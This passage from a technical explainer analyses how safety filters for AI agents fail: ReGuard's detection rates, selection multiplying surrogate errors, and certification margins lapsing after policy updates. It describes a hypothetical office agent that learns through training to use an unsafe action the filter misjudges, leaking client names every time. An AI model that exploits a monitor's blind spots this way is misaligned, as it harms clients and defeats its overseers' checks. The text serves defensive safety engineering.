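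These results show that the filter can help agents of different sizes, but they don't establish a limit on failures for a new agent. All three agents came from the same model family and chose from the same three steering commands, whereas an office agent can write any email and combine tools in ways that never occurred in training.

ReGuard's own errors are also too large for a strict guarantee. In a driving test without a separate agent, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the car's true state failed in 13.2%. ReGuard detected only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover.

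The same detection rate can mean different risks for different agents. Suppose one agent proposes an unrecoverable action on 1% of steps and another does so on 5%. If the filter misses 44% of these actions for both, it lets them through on 0.44% of the first agent's steps and 2.2% of the second's.

In another experiment, ReGuard couldn't carry out its own fallback and instead gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The prompt already contained the correct steering command, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver. Its advice cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4% for an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% for one who followed advice only if it seemed especially urgent. Safety again depended on the driver's policy, because the driver could ignore the fallback.

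Pandya and colleagues also tested a shopping agent that had to keep a cart under $50. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. They note that their method needs a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, which many agent tasks lack, and that each filter is trained for one fixed safety rule.

### When training finds the filter's mistakes

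The Llama agents in the driving test had not trained with ReGuard in place. An agent that trains with a filter in place can drift toward actions the filter misjudges, even if nobody intends it to.

Model-based reinforcement learning has the same problem, known as model exploitation. The algorithm trains a policy inside an imperfect learned model of the environment. If an error in the model makes an action look better than it is, training makes the policy choose that action more often. In Seo and colleagues' driving simulation, for example, the avoidance policy learned to rely on an impossible jump to safety.

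Even when a policy's reward comes from the real task, the safety filter's errors determine which harmful actions succeed. Suppose an office agent can share a report in 1,000 ways. One of them leaks client names, but the surrogate predicts that it is safe. If the agent uses each way equally often, it leaks names in 0.1% of tasks. If the leaking method is the fastest and training rewards speed, the agent may learn to use it every time, which would raise the leak rate to 100% without any change to the filter or surrogate.

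Oh and colleagues' theorem on training with a filter avoids this problem because their filter recognises every unsafe action. With an imperfect filter, the designer can limit how much the leak rate rises by restricting how far training moves the policy. If no complete run becomes more than ten times as likely as before, a leak rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 1%. A 20-step run stays within that limit if no action becomes more than about 12% more likely at any step, since $1.12^{20}\approx9.6$.

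#### How selection multiplies a small error rate

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, analyse selection in chemistry, materials science and machine learning, where a surrogate predicts the result of an expensive experiment. Suppose the surrogate seriously overrates a fraction p of candidates, and a search picks the highest-rated of N. In the worst case, every overrated candidate beats all the others, so the chance of picking one is

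$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

For p = 0.1%, this is about 9.5% with 100 candidates and 63% with 1,000.

A surrogate's average error may be a poor predictor of whether the selected candidate is overrated. In one of Ma and Zhao's tasks, two surrogates built in the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. When each was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, the pick was never overrated with the first surrogate and always overrated with the second. The result depended on whether the errors fell on the candidates with the highest predicted scores.

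The designer should therefore measure errors after selection. Ma and Zhao's audit draws a new set of candidates, lets the surrogate choose, and tests only the winner. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the winner is overrated at most 1% of the time. Testing random candidates instead would, when N = 100, require showing that at most 0.01% are overrated, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The equivalent for a filter is to finish training the agent and then test it on fresh tasks with the filter on.

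A conformal threshold calibrated on random candidates still has this problem. With a permitted error rate of 20% and 120 tests, such a threshold held for new random candidates but failed for up to 99% of the selected ones. Thresholds from the selection audit, also with 120 tests, failed at most 15% of the time.

#### Predictions may propose, but real tests must certify

Ma and Zhao's central rule is that predictions may guide a search in any way, but only true evaluations may count as evidence for its conclusions. They prove that following this rule keeps the conclusions valid with a chosen probability, however bad the surrogate is, although a bad one can waste tests.

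They also give a counterexample that shows what can go wrong without the rule. A procedure choosing between two candidates treats the surrogate's predictions as measurements, and it certifies the wrong candidate every time without running any real tests. An engineer would make the same mistake by running 1,000 simulated tasks with the surrogate and recording them as 1,000 tasks the new agent completed safely.

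The rule still allows using the surrogate to suggest training data, pick likely failures for testing, or rank several updates. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a surrogate's suggestions cut the number of real evaluations needed to reach a target from 204 to 94. Predictions can also contribute to certification if they are calibrated with real measurements.

At runtime, the filter has to judge most actions from predictions alone, since testing an action for real would mean carrying it out. The designer therefore needs evidence for the margin from real runs, which show how far those predictions can be wrong.

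Ma and Zhao treat each certificate as valid only until the trained surrogate or the source of candidates changes. In one experiment, they gradually changed the source of candidates. Their worst-case bound became useless after a shift of 3% in total variation distance, but measured failures first exceeded the permitted rate at a shift of about 20%. An old certificate can therefore remain valid under larger shifts than the theory guarantees, but in practice the size of the shift is unknown. New tests after the shift restored a valid certificate in all 48 cases.

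### An update to the office agent

Suppose the surrogate and the office agent differ by at most 0.0004 per step, and the surrogate predicts a 0.2% risk. With a perfect simulator and judge and unlimited rollouts, the bound on harm over 20 steps is

$$0.2\%+20\times0.04\%=1\%.$$

An update changes the agent's choices by up to 0.0016 per step. The mismatch can then be as high as 0.002, and the bound becomes

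$$0.2\%+20\times0.2\%=4.2\%.$$

The updated agent may still leak in fewer than 1% of tasks, but the old margin is no longer enough to prove it. A stricter threshold can't fix this, because the mismatch alone would allow a 4% leak rate even if the surrogate predicted no risk.

Waiting for disagreements to appear would be a poor way to notice the change. If the two policies now disagree in about 4% of tasks, the company needs around 75 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. The margin should therefore lapse as soon as the company installs the update. The company then has four main options.

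Shortening the horizon can let a margin carry over to a new policy. With a mismatch of 0.002 per step, a margin of 0.8 points covers four steps, after which the agent would have to hand the remaining 16 to a person. Letting the agent continue after a new check every four steps would not preserve the original 1% limit, because five periods with a 1% limit each allow up to 5% in total.

The company can retrain the surrogate on actions collected from the new agent, then test it on separate runs. If retraining brings the mismatch back to 0.0004, the old margin works again. However, counting episodes without a disagreement would support only a bound that holds on average across starting states, while the original guarantee needs a bound for every starting state. Using a copy of the updated agent as the surrogate would remove the mismatch entirely, but a single check with 10,000 rollouts of 19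 further actions would take 190,000 agent calls.

The company can switch to a backup-based check. This removes policy mismatch, and later updates don't reintroduce it. The filter has to check all 20 actions instead of only the first, and the total risk it allows, including the backup's own initial risk, must stay within 1%. One simulation per action may be enough when stopping has a certain outcome, as with file permissions, but each action takes thousands of rollouts when chance affects the outcome. The company also has to build backups for tasks such as database migrations, because the agent can't take any action that lacks one.

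The last option is to make a weaker claim. The company can keep the filter and state a limit of 4.2%, which allows up to 42 expected leaks in 1,000 tasks instead of 10. Or it can keep the 1% limit but apply it only to the average task. This gives up the protection for each starting state and requires a new direct test of 299 episodes without a leak, which the company would have to repeat after the next update.
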